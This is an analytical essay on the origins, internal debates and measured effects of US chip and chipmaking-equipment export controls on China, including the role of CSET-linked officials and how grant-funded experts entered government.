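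Denying a country finished chips helps its own chipmakers grow, because buyers who can't get foreign chips have a reason to pay local firms to make them. That money doesn't help the local firms much if they can't get chipmaking machines either. Khan expected equipment makers to lose some revenue at first but very little in the long run, because the world needs roughly the same number of chips wherever they are made. If a fab isn't built in China, somebody will probably build one elsewhere and buy the same machines. A company that sells chips to China has no such replacement for the customers it loses.

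Controls on equipment are also easier to enforce than controls on chips. The machines fill rooms, break easily and usually need the maker's own engineers to install them, so they are much harder than chips to pass on through shell companies. Khan knew of no case in which a Chinese buyer had diverted one to another factory.

### CSET's plan to keep selling chips

On 10 January 2019, seven weeks before Georgetown University announced the centre, the newly formed CSET wrote to a senior export control official at the Commerce Department. The letter, *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019), mentioned an ongoing project on AI exports and warned of substantial risks if democracies lost their lead.

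Two of those who later became White House officials wrote mainly about the strategy behind such controls. *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020), which Tarun Chhabra co-wrote, called for the United States to work with its allies on a "democratic way of AI". CSET summarised the plan as ten initiatives, meant partly to stop authoritarian governments from misusing the technology. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan recalls arguing in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020 that Washington was paying too much attention to data and too little to computing power.

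Khan developed the detailed plan, partly with Flynn. Under the final version, from January 2021, the United States and its allies would keep China dependent on imported chips and then deny them only to dangerous buyers, such as the military and human rights abusers.

In a separate box in his report, Khan argued for continuing to sell chips to everyone else. He wrote that this would spare China's civilian economy and keep American chip companies strong. It would also hold back China's own chip industry, because Chinese companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, compared with about $15 billion a year in state subsidies to Chinese chipmakers. He warned that a broad ban on chips could do the American industry severe and irreparable harm.

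In another box, Khan connected chips to the safety concerns of CSET's founding donor. He proposed that sellers of the chips used to train the most advanced AI report who bought them and how many. If the reports showed that a buyer was developing AI unsafely, in a way that could start a "race to the bottom", governments could stop sales to that buyer. Khan also wanted cloud computing companies to check the identity of customers who rented large amounts of computing power, since renting chips would otherwise be an easy way around a ban on buying them.

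The Wire China summarises these reports as calls to control the flow of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This summary is accurate for equipment but misleading for chips, because CSET's researchers wanted most chip sales to continue.

Like CSET, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, wanted allied controls. In September 2020, it urged the United States to agree on controls with other countries that make semiconductors instead of acting alone (ITIF 2020).

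### What the Trump administration had already tried

The first Trump administration had used chips against China before any of CSET's researchers entered the White House. In 2019 it put the telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Bown (2021), in *The Missing Chips*, noted that the administration could have chosen financial sanctions but tried to cut off Huawei's supply of parts instead, and called its approach to the supply chain clumsy. Even chips designed by American companies are often made abroad, so suppliers could argue that their goods were not American exports, as Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) told The Wire China.

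The administration closed this gap in 2020 with the foreign direct product rule. Export controls normally cover goods that leave the United States or contain enough American parts. This rule also covers goods made entirely abroad if their makers used certain American technology, software or equipment. Since every advanced fab uses American machines, the United States could now forbid TSMC from making chips in Taiwan for Huawei. TSMC complied, which Khan took as proof that the method worked. But he wanted governments to use it sparingly, because it imposed American law on allies and was hard to enforce.

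The Trump administration pressed the Dutch over ASML's machines and also put SMIC on the Entity List. Khan considered the licensing rules for SMIC too permissive to have much effect. Still, Biden's officials inherited a target, a legal method and a first success with an ally. McGuire, then at the National Security Commission on AI, told The Wire China that he and his colleagues saw a chokepoint in the supply chain, and that Trump's measures had shown the government had the tools to use it.

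### Former CSET staff in the White House

CSET's former staff worked mainly at the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, and at the White House science office. Matheny oversaw technology policy at both. Chhabra became the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, and several former officials told The Wire China he was a key architect of the controls. Khan helped design them. Buchanan held several White House jobs, including special adviser on AI.

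Not everyone in the group came from CSET. According to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire had spent a decade as a State Department civil servant and was on loan from the department when he worked for the commission. At the NSC, he and Chhabra, with the council's international economics staff, led a study of which chokepoints would work and which laws the government could use. The government therefore did its own analysis rather than simply adopting Khan's.

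Khan had closer ties to the donors' world than most officials. He co-wrote *AI Policy Levers*, a review of the American government's tools for shaping AI, which Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI published in March 2021 (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021). The report thanks Matheny, Flynn, Toner and Open Philanthropy's Muehlhauser for their comments.

Work on equipment controls began during the Biden transition. The Wire China reports that the future officials were instructed to start on it, but not who instructed them. They soon extended the plan to AI chips. By the summer of 2021, Chhabra's directorate had set out its approach in an internal strategy paper, and the Principals Committee, a group of cabinet-level officials, had approved it. A first version of the controls was ready by the end of the year. At a Christmas party, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, reportedly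 asked why the United States should not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. The United States applied the foreign direct product rule to Russia in February 2022, eight months before the China controls came out.

Biden approved the China controls by early 2022, according to The Wire China. He asked his staff to keep them narrow and talked of using a scalpel. But four people remembered him telling his team to "go for the jugular" in competing with China more generally. Officials could probably have cited one instruction or the other to support almost any version of the rules.

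Buchanan remembers Sullivan giving the small group "a lot of rope" while most of the government was busy with the pandemic, Afghanistan and Ukraine. He also says the process was slow and that there were many objections to answer. In one meeting, he says, somebody told him that he had worked out the theory but the others in the room were dealing with practice. Matheny was already looking for the next such opportunity, and asked how many more there might be. Officials later took similar steps on equipment for biology, but Buchanan thinks they never found anything else as powerful as chips.

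### The argument inside the government

According to Chivvis and Hsia, the NSC, the Pentagon and the Departments of State and Energy wanted strong controls, while the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative were more doubtful. The Treasury objected most loudly. All accepted some controls, but they disagreed about where to set the limits and whether the controls would work.

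Treasury officials thought China would catch up whatever the United States did. They preferred to keep China using American technology, which would give Washington more leverage in later negotiations over AI, and feared that a ban would push China to build its own industry. This was close to Khan's published argument for selling China finished chips, but Khan relied on equipment controls to stop China from building that industry, and the Treasury doubted that anything would. On chips, at least, the White House group had moved a long way from CSET's plan.

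The NSC's technology staff replied mainly that it was important to act early. They assumed that AI systems would keep getting more capable as the computing power used to train them grew, so a small early restriction could make a large difference later. They also argued that China was already trying to replace foreign suppliers, so selling it more chips would not keep it dependent for long. Biden sided with them, but the dispute slowed the decision and led to a more cautious start, with plans to update the rules about once a year.

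Commerce itself was not fully united. The secretary, Gina Raimondo, leaned towards the Treasury's view, but the official in charge of export controls, Alan Estevez, had spent most of his career at the Defense Department. In CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), recorded three weeks after the rules came out, he said that nobody had ever told him to balance security against trade. He had an obvious reason at that point to present his department as firm and united. He joined CSET's advisory board three years later, but nothing in the interview suggests that his views came from CSET.

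Accounts differ on how American companies responded to the controls. Chivvis and Hsia write that equipment makers were generally more supportive than chip companies because they sold less to China. The Wire China reports that the three largest American equipment makers, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, hired a well-known lobbyist and sent Congress and the agencies a large number of letters. The equipment makers may have objected too, but more politely. One person told The Wire China that they cooperated just enough to persuade officials to write narrow rules, and so kept much of their Chinese business. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, fought the controls harder but with less success, although the first rules seem to have caught it by surprise.

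### From the Taiwan crisis to 7 October

The controls still weren't public in the summer of 2022. Talks with the Netherlands and Japan were moving slowly, and Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, its most powerful chip. Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it.

On 2 August Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. China responded by firing missiles into the waters around the island and sending almost 200 aircraft into Taiwan's air defence zone within a week. On 26 August the administration privately told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell the H100 and an older chip, the A100, to China. One official told Chivvis and Hsia that China's reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger" on the full rules. Another told The Wire China that the crisis did not directly prompt the controls but made steps already under way more urgent.

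Estevez gave a more mundane explanation when CNAS's Martijn Rasser asked him in October why the government had not given the allies more time. He said the timing "just worked out" because the rule was complex and was now ready. Estevez was still negotiating with allies, so he could hardly have said that a crisis over Taiwan had made the decision easier. But people looking back on that tense summer may also see it as more of a turning point than it was. In both explanations, officials had planned the controls long before Pelosi's trip.

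On 16 September Sullivan explained the principle behind the coming rules. He said the United States had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in certain technologies, but now needed "as large of a lead as possible". This was partly because officials expected that China could soon link enough older chips together to match the computing power of newer ones, and that it would accept the extra cost and energy use.

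CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes the rules as four measures that support each other:

- Chinese buyers could no longer get the most powerful AI chips. The ban covered chips that could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Most chips for video games stayed legal because they lacked the fast connections needed to train large AI models.
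- Chinese companies could no longer design such chips with American software and have a foreign fab make them.
- Chinese fabs could no longer buy American equipment for advanced production, which for the main type of processor meant roughly 16 nm and below.
- Chinese toolmakers could no longer buy American components to build replacements for that equipment.

Sellers could still apply for licences, but with a presumption of denial. Americans also needed permission to help Chinese fabs make advanced chips, even if they were only adjusting a machine. The controls mostly did not affect older types of chip, such as those in cars and washing machines.

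Compared with Khan's report of January 2021, the rules look familiar on equipment and very different on chips.

| Question | Khan, January 2021 | Rules of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced equipment for Chinese fabs | Presumptive denial | Presumption of denial |
| Fabs in China owned by allied companies | Possible exemptions, with conditions | Case-by-case decisions |
| AI chips for ordinary Chinese businesses | Sales continue, with reporting | Presumption of denial above the performance limit |
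| Foreign direct product rule | Sparing use, if cooperation fails | Broad use for advanced chips |
| Role of allies | All producing countries act together | United States acts first |

Even the similarities on equipment have more than one explanation. Khan had considered four limits, including one of 16 nm, which he expected to be highly effective in the medium or long term. But chipmakers also adopted a new transistor structure at about that size, and it needs different tools, so any engineer might have chosen the same limit. The most suggestive match is the phrase "skin in the game". Khan had used it to argue that America could win over the Dutch and Japanese by restricting its own equipment too. Estevez used it to defend going first, but he said it came from the allies, and it is a common expression.

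Khan's plan for chips depended on separating peaceful buyers from dangerous ones, which officials no longer trusted as an approach. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, but the centres kept getting them through shell companies, according to CSIS. China's policy of military-civil fusion made peaceful and dangerous buyers even harder to tell apart. The new rules barred even American companies from taking the most powerful chips to their own data centres in China.

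The decision to act alone on equipment was another departure from CSET's advice. In a brief published earlier in 2022, CSET recommended avoiding unilateral controls because they might encourage American toolmakers to move production abroad. Applied Materials already did half of its manufacturing in Singapore. CSET added that the foreign direct product rule could block sales from foreign factories for a while, but would give companies a reason to stop using American technology. By then, many of the people behind CSET's earlier reports had moved to the White House and were preparing unilateral controls.

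### Agreements with allies and later revisions

Estevez called the American move a "down payment" on a deal with the Netherlands and Japan. Both countries had been reluctant, but the talks sped up after October. In January 2023 Sullivan met separately with Dutch and Japanese officials at Blair House, the government's guest house, and gave them a piece of fabric showing three bound arrows, a reference to a Japanese parable about strength in numbers. By the end of the month, both had agreed to follow the American lead.

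They kept arguing with Washington about which tools and companies to restrict and whether their engineers could service machines already in China. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that Japan mainly wanted to keep China from using AI for military purposes, but was obviously following the United States. He said the Japanese government could accept losing the profits but not a conflict with Washington.

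The first rules banned the sale of a chip to China only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia soon made versions of its chips with slower connections, the A800 and H800, and sold them legally in China. In October 2023 the Commerce Department banned those sales too. The new limits depended on a chip's total performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether its maker had designed or marketed it for data centres. The department also extended the rules to the foreign branches of Chinese companies.

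This revision took months of argument. Raimondo's department proposed letting Nvidia keep selling a chip roughly equal to the A800, but the White House and the Departments of Defense, State and Energy refused. Buchanan now thinks the government should have used the 2023 measure from the start. He would also have acted sooner on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

The government restricted that memory in December 2024. It also applied the foreign direct product rule to advanced chipmaking equipment made anywhere in the world, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands. By then there were reports that TSMC might have unknowingly made chips for Huawei, and officials had begun to look more closely at what fabs were producing and for whom. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a framework for controlling sales of AI chips worldwide. Trump's Commerce Department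 rescinded it in May 2025, and that summer his administration allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a less powerful chip, in return for 15% of the revenue.

Khan criticised going further by selling China a slower version of Nvidia's next generation of chips. He told The Wire China that Chinese companies could make up for the lower speed by buying more chips, and that unlimited sales would amount to cancelling the policy. In 2021 he had wanted to let ordinary Chinese companies buy American chips. Neither he nor the other officials explained in these interviews when or why he changed his mind, though his experience in government and the rapid progress of AI are likely reasons.

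### The reasons officials gave

According to the published rules, which focused on weapons, China was using supercomputers to improve its nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and other arms. Estevez also cited radar, precision weapons, autonomous vehicles and the use of AI to suppress China's own population. He denied wanting to damage the Chinese economy.

Chivvis and Hsia report that other officials saw the controls as essential to winning the race to artificial general intelligence, and that the NSC used informal contacts at leading AI companies when it assessed the risks. Buchanan traces his own conviction to 2020, when researchers led by Dario Amodei published evidence that AI systems improved predictably with more computing power, and OpenAI released GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. But he insists that the controls made sense even without a belief in general AI, because the chips were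 already useful for designing nuclear weapons and breaking codes.

These reasons are compatible, and the agencies did not need to agree on one. The Pentagon could support the rules because it worried about the Chinese military, while Chhabra's staff could support them because they expected AI to advance quickly. It is therefore hard to say which reason was decisive. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI plan but had no part in the 2022 rules, dismisses the military case as "a nice lie" and thinks the real aim was economic competition.

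Outsiders trace the policy to different sources. In Noahpinion's *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*, Miller begins with US fears of what China might do in Taiwan within a decade. He says the United States had few other ways to influence Chinese military power over that period. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes the policy partly to "compute governance", the idea of controlling AI by restricting the hardware it runs on. Khan's proposal to monitor AI chips is an example of that idea, which lends this explanation some support.

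Neither Estevez in 2022 nor the officials quoted by The Wire China mentioned the danger that people might lose control of AI or presented preventing a catastrophe as the purpose of the controls. Buchanan says the controls buy time. Some people worried about AI safety defend an American lead the same way, but Buchanan wants the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use that time to adopt AI faster than their rivals.

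### Whether CSET directed the controls

The testimony supports much of Jacobin's claim. People from CSET worked on the controls from the transition onward, one of them became a key architect, and they brought years of research that few others in government had done. Allen told The Wire China that CSET and the National Security Commission on AI were the two most influential institutions outside government in thinking through such policies. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *[Linkpost] Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, one commenter disputed most of Jacobin's account of the rules' effects but accepted that CSET had been a major contributor.

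"Carefully directed" is too strong. CSET had no authority over its former staff, and neither The Wire China nor Chivvis and Hsia report that it told them what to do. CSET had publicly advised continuing to sell chips for civilian use and not acting alone on equipment, and the government did the opposite on both. Sullivan and Biden could have stopped the plan at any point, and the Treasury tried to weaken it. Some of the people who went furthest beyond CSET's reports had helped write them, so their influence came from their government positions as well as their research.

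Whether longtermists were "key players", as Jacobin wrote earlier, depends on who counts as a longtermist. Khan and Matheny had clear links to the researchers and donors who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Chhabra may have mattered most, but The Wire China does not describe him as an effective altruist or a longtermist, and neither a past job at CSET nor support for export controls makes him one. McGuire came from the State Department by way of a commission that Congress had created.

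The witnesses also have reasons to exaggerate the group's importance. Many of the officials who describe a small group that saw the issue early belonged to it or worked closely with it, and Buchanan says he is proud of what they did. Treasury officials had no such motive, and Chivvis and Hsia record them arguing with the NSC over a policy that the NSC's technology staff were driving. Those arguments are better evidence of the group's influence than its members' recollections.

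## What measurements show about the effects of the chip controls

Credit for the October 2022 controls matters little unless they did some good. Their effects are hard to measure because nobody knows what China would have built with free access to American chips and machines. Researchers have compared Huawei with Nvidia, Chinese models with American ones, and affected companies with unaffected ones. Some of these researchers share CSET's donors. Open Philanthropy funded both CNAS and Epoch AI, a research group that produced many of the estimates below, though Epoch AI publishes its methods and error ranges, which makes its work easier to check.

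### Chips made in China

The evidence is strongest for the equipment controls. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) compared China's chip industry with a hypothetical one in which SMIC received its first EUV lithography machine in 2019. In that scenario, SMIC buys many more machines, the state pays for new factories, and SMIC becomes the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. In reality, China remained a marginal producer. The comparison is an informed guess, and it depends heavily on a machine whose export the Dutch blocked three years before the October 2022 rules.

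In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output, and that its best chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. Huawei would therefore have roughly 1/25 as much computing power to sell. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, because SMIC cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC and China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines by then. But Nvidia also leads American rivals that can use TSMC freely, so the controls account for only part of the gap.

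Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output have varied widely. In 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) cites sales of about 1.5 million units of Huawei's two main AI chips by the end of March 2026. Some of the difference may come from TSMC, which according to AI Frontiers made over 2 million chips for a Huawei shell company by the end of 2024. If so, many of Huawei's chips came from evading the controls rather than from Chinese factories.

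Cottier and Bye also used satellite images to count the cooling units at a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. From that count, they estimated that it could run chips with the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That makes it one of the largest AI data centres in China, with about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

### Smuggled and rented chips

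Chinese companies also use many American chips, some of them illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power for AI. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI blended two estimates to reach this figure. The first started with the known allegations, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false reports, chips that never arrived and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers in China by how much each might sell, which gave about 700,000. The weakest input is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI guessed was about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the allegations,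 and courts have not yet ruled on most of the evidence.

Earlier estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS (2025) modeled smuggling in 2024 and estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of 140,000. A ChinaTalk analyst extended that model to 2025, and Epoch AI borrowed part of it. Trade statistics offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) traces other routes, including purchases by universities, using Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data.

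Smuggling on this scale shows that chips get past the controls, but the prices suggest that the controls still restrict supply. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that a rack of B300s had reached $2.8 million on the black market. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if they could easily get enough computing power elsewhere.

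Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also legally rent restricted chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a think tank co-founded by Coefficient Giving's Caleb Watney, forecast that this rented capacity would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). It forecast a Chinese total of 4.6 million in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65% of the 2027 total on American-designed chips. The institute made these forecasts before the United States restricted such rentals.

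### How far behind Chinese models are

The hardware gap is much larger than the gap between the models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, while a closed one is available only through its maker. Raschka measured the lag by counting the days since a public closed model first reached Kimi's score on a general index. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that because no better open model appeared.

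Other measures mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI averaged the gap on its own index over 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests, some with questions developers cannot see in advance. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covered only cybersecurity.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | About 3 months |
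| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026, general index | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| Barry | China's GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Institute for Progress, via ServerNews | Leading Chinese models | About 6.5 months |

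The longer lag on private tests suggests that scores on public tests make open models look somewhat better than they are. Raschka also notes that American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

None of these figures measures how far behind Chinese models would be without the controls. Something other than chips evidently matters a good deal. Amazon can buy any chip it likes, but Raschka found that the company's open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi.

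Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may partly explain the short lag. The Institute for Progress considers it a key reason why the lag is only about six months even though the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan accepted that Chinese laboratories had used distillation on a large scale, but argued that it can improve a model only so far and does not fully explain their progress. To the extent that distillation does explain it, Chinese developers can follow American ones closely but not overtake them, and the short lag overstates what they could do alone.

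Chinese developers have also found ways to get more out of each chip, and they had time to buy chips before the rules covered them. Allen told Congress that Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year after the first controls, when it could still legally sell A800 and H800 chips there, though that figure covers all Nvidia's products. By Epoch AI's count, China later bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025. A strong Chinese model from this period is therefore poor evidence of what a company can do without American chips.

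AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models. The controls may have done more to limit how many people could use the models. DeepSeek had to restrict access after releasing its R1 model, presumably because it lacked the chips to serve everyone. But press reports claimed that up to 80% of China's AI chips were idle, many of them in badly run data centres.

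### What the controls cost

China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21% in 2022 to 13% in 2024. Nvidia's Chinese sales still rose in dollars, but its sales elsewhere grew faster during the AI boom. These figures only compare Nvidia with its own past, and its Chinese sales might have risen much more without the controls.

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compared companies affected by the 2022 rules with unaffected ones, among the 30 companies in a leading semiconductor share index in September 2024. It used the companies' calls with investors to identify which were affected. Affected companies spent 68% more on research and development in the two years after the rules than in the two years before, while unaffected companies spent 27% more. After the United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019, both groups had raised spending by about 30%.

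This is decent evidence that the controls did not cripple American and allied chip companies, but it doesn't show that they helped. The 2022 rules targeted chips for AI data centres, so the affected companies were the ones supplying the AI boom. The study would also miss companies that had dropped out of the index by 2024. CSIS itself cites a broader study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which covered American export controls in all industries since 1997 and found lower share prices, profits, bank lending and employment at affected firms.

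China has also retaliated. In 2023 it barred the American memory maker Micron from critical infrastructure and began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In December 2024 it banned exports of both metals to the United States, a day after Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China. It restricted rare earth exports in 2025, but by then it was also responding to American tariffs, so the harm from the chip controls alone is hard to isolate.

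### American policy since the H20 deal

The August 2025 deal on H20 sales had little effect because Beijing restricted imports of the chip. After a summit with Xi Jinping later that year, Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved customers. In January 2026 the United States began to consider applications one by one, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan and were subject to a 25% tariff.

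The United States approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, but China restricted imports. Deliveries were still negligible in July (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). ByteDance and Tencent received the first limited batches in August, but had to keep most of their US-licensed chips outside mainland China (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

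The administration tightened the rules on renting chips while it was loosening those on selling them. It began reviewing overseas rentals in the summer, after the release of Kimi K3 drew attention to them, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Under a new rule that took effect on 19 November, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide companies based in China with computing power equivalent to more than roughly 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, with an exception for American companies.

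The Commerce Department's export control bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule (BIS 2026). Treasury officials had been the most vocal opponents of the controls in 2022.

### Whether the controls sped up Chinese self-reliance

Supporters of the controls can cite a forecast that has held up so far. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) assumed that Huawei would make twice as many chips in 2025 as the highest public estimate, and far more after that. Even with those assumptions, it projected that Huawei would have only 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Somala and Bye's later estimate for 2026 also works out to about 4%. In this view, Chinese chipmakers are growing but falling further behind, mainly because of the equipment controls.

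Critics of the controls point to chip sales in China. Market research cited in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) shows that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips there in the first half of 2026, up 86% from a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments fell 44% to 678,000. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) links the controls to faster chip production in China and argues that scarcity probably prompted many of the efficient methods that Chinese developers have since released for free. This account is plausible, though Hugging Face has an interest in it because it hosts open models.

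CFR argues that Huawei's growing sales cannot make up for the lower quality of its chips when China's demand for computing power is rising so quickly. If Hugging Face is right that efficient methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs, CFR is counting the wrong thing. Market share is also a poor guide, because a local company's share rises automatically when its main competitor has to leave. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported that Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models even though domestic chips held over half the market.

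The two sides are also partly describing different controls. The chip ban leads customers to buy from Huawei, as Khan warned in 2021, while the equipment ban limits what Huawei can sell them.

The H200 episode came closest to testing his alternative of keeping China dependent by selling to it. Washington offered the chips, but Beijing turned most of them away. This suggests that China would have pursued self-reliance whatever the United States did, as some Biden officials had argued. But Beijing might have responded differently in 2021, before more than three years of controls gave it good reason to distrust American supplies.

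### Whether the controls made a catastrophe less likely

Chip counts and test scores do not measure the accidents and arms races that worried Open Philanthropy when it funded CSET.

Barry's cybersecurity figure comes closest. If the controls hold back Chinese open-weight models, they also delay when anyone in the world can download a capable hacking tool, which gives defenders extra months to fix their software. But if the chip shortage also pushed Chinese developers to find and publish methods that need less computing power, the controls may have made dangerous models easier to build everywhere.

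An American lead is also supposed to give developers time to be careful. By the measures above, that lead is between three and ten months. None of the studies measures whether American companies used any of it for extra testing. The controls may also have changed the risk of war, by weakening China's armed forces or making China more hostile, and there is no good measure of that either. Better evidence would include how long companies test their models before release, with and without a close Chinese rival, and whether American and Chinese officials became more or less willing to discuss military accidents after October 2022.

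## How grant-funded staff entered government, from personnel documents

Some critics of the chip controls say a billionaire paid for the officials who wrote them. Readers can check this claim against personnel records, which show who employed an official and who paid the salary.

### Three routes and who pays

Most outside experts who join the American government become ordinary employees. The government pays them, and federal law generally forbids anyone else to pay them for their official work.

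The second route is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets universities, local governments and certain non-profits lend staff to federal agencies. *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the official guidance from the Office of Personnel Management, describes two arrangements. On a "detail", the expert stays on the home organisation's payroll, and the agency repays all, some or none of the cost. On a temporary appointment, the expert becomes a federal employee. Either can last two years and be extended by up to two more. The expert must already have worked for the home organisation for at least 90 days, and both sides must sign an agreement.

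*Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed 53 agreements to lend experts to four agencies. The agencies most often reimbursed all or most of the expert's pay and benefits, and they covered the full cost in 25 cases. The sample was not representative and did not include the White House. GAO picked these agencies as likely users of the Act, but experts on loan still made up less than 1% of their civilian workforce.

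The third route is a fellowship in Congress, where an outside organisation pays the fellow and a senator, representative or committee directs the work. OPM's guidance covers only federal agencies, so these fellowships probably rest on rules other than the 1970 Act, though press reports often say the Act allows them too.

| Route | Who pays | Who directs the work |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary appointment | Government | Government |
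| Temporary appointment under the 1970 Act | Government | Federal agency |
| Detail under the 1970 Act | Home organisation, with full, partial or no repayment by the agency | Federal agency |
| Outside fellowship in Congress | Fellowship organisation or its donors | Congressional office |

Experts on loan to an agency must follow most of the ethics laws that bind permanent staff. They may not work on a matter that would directly affect their own finances or those of their home organisation. But as GAO describes it, this ban does not mention the home organisation's donors. If a university's donor owns shares in an AI company, a professor on loan from that university could work on AI policy without breaking the rule. Much of the dispute about CSET's former staff concerns this gap.

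### Ben Buchanan's documents

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, published *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, an account of Buchanan's personnel file, which it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. According to the article, Matheny used the 1970 Act to hire Buchanan, who was directing CSET's CyberAI project at the time, and asked him to help with AI policy. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government repaid the university at the end of each month. This arrangement is consistent with a detail rather than an appointment, since an agency cannot repay a university for the salary of someone it has appointed.

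The documents therefore indicate that taxpayers, rather than CSET's donors, funded Buchanan's White House work through Georgetown. Open Philanthropy paid for a separate fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy at Georgetown from December 2021, but it did not name the fellow or the host in its record, so the grant is not evidence about Buchanan.

The documents do confirm a personal connection, since CSET's founding director brought in one of the center's senior staff. This was a normal way to use the Act, as GAO found that agencies most often arranged such loans through existing relationships instead of advertising the job. But the practice also means that a small network can fill posts without competing for them, and the network's funders have helped decide who is in it.

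The Washington Examiner also pointed out that Moskovitz invested in Anthropic at about the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House, and that Anthropic later supported the chip controls. The dates make this a weak argument, because future Biden officials started work on the equipment controls during the transition, when Anthropic barely existed, and the company did not send its letter of support until 2025. The newspaper acknowledged that ties to CSET do not prove that the think tank or its donors dictated anyone's opinions, and that donors often support people who already agree with them.

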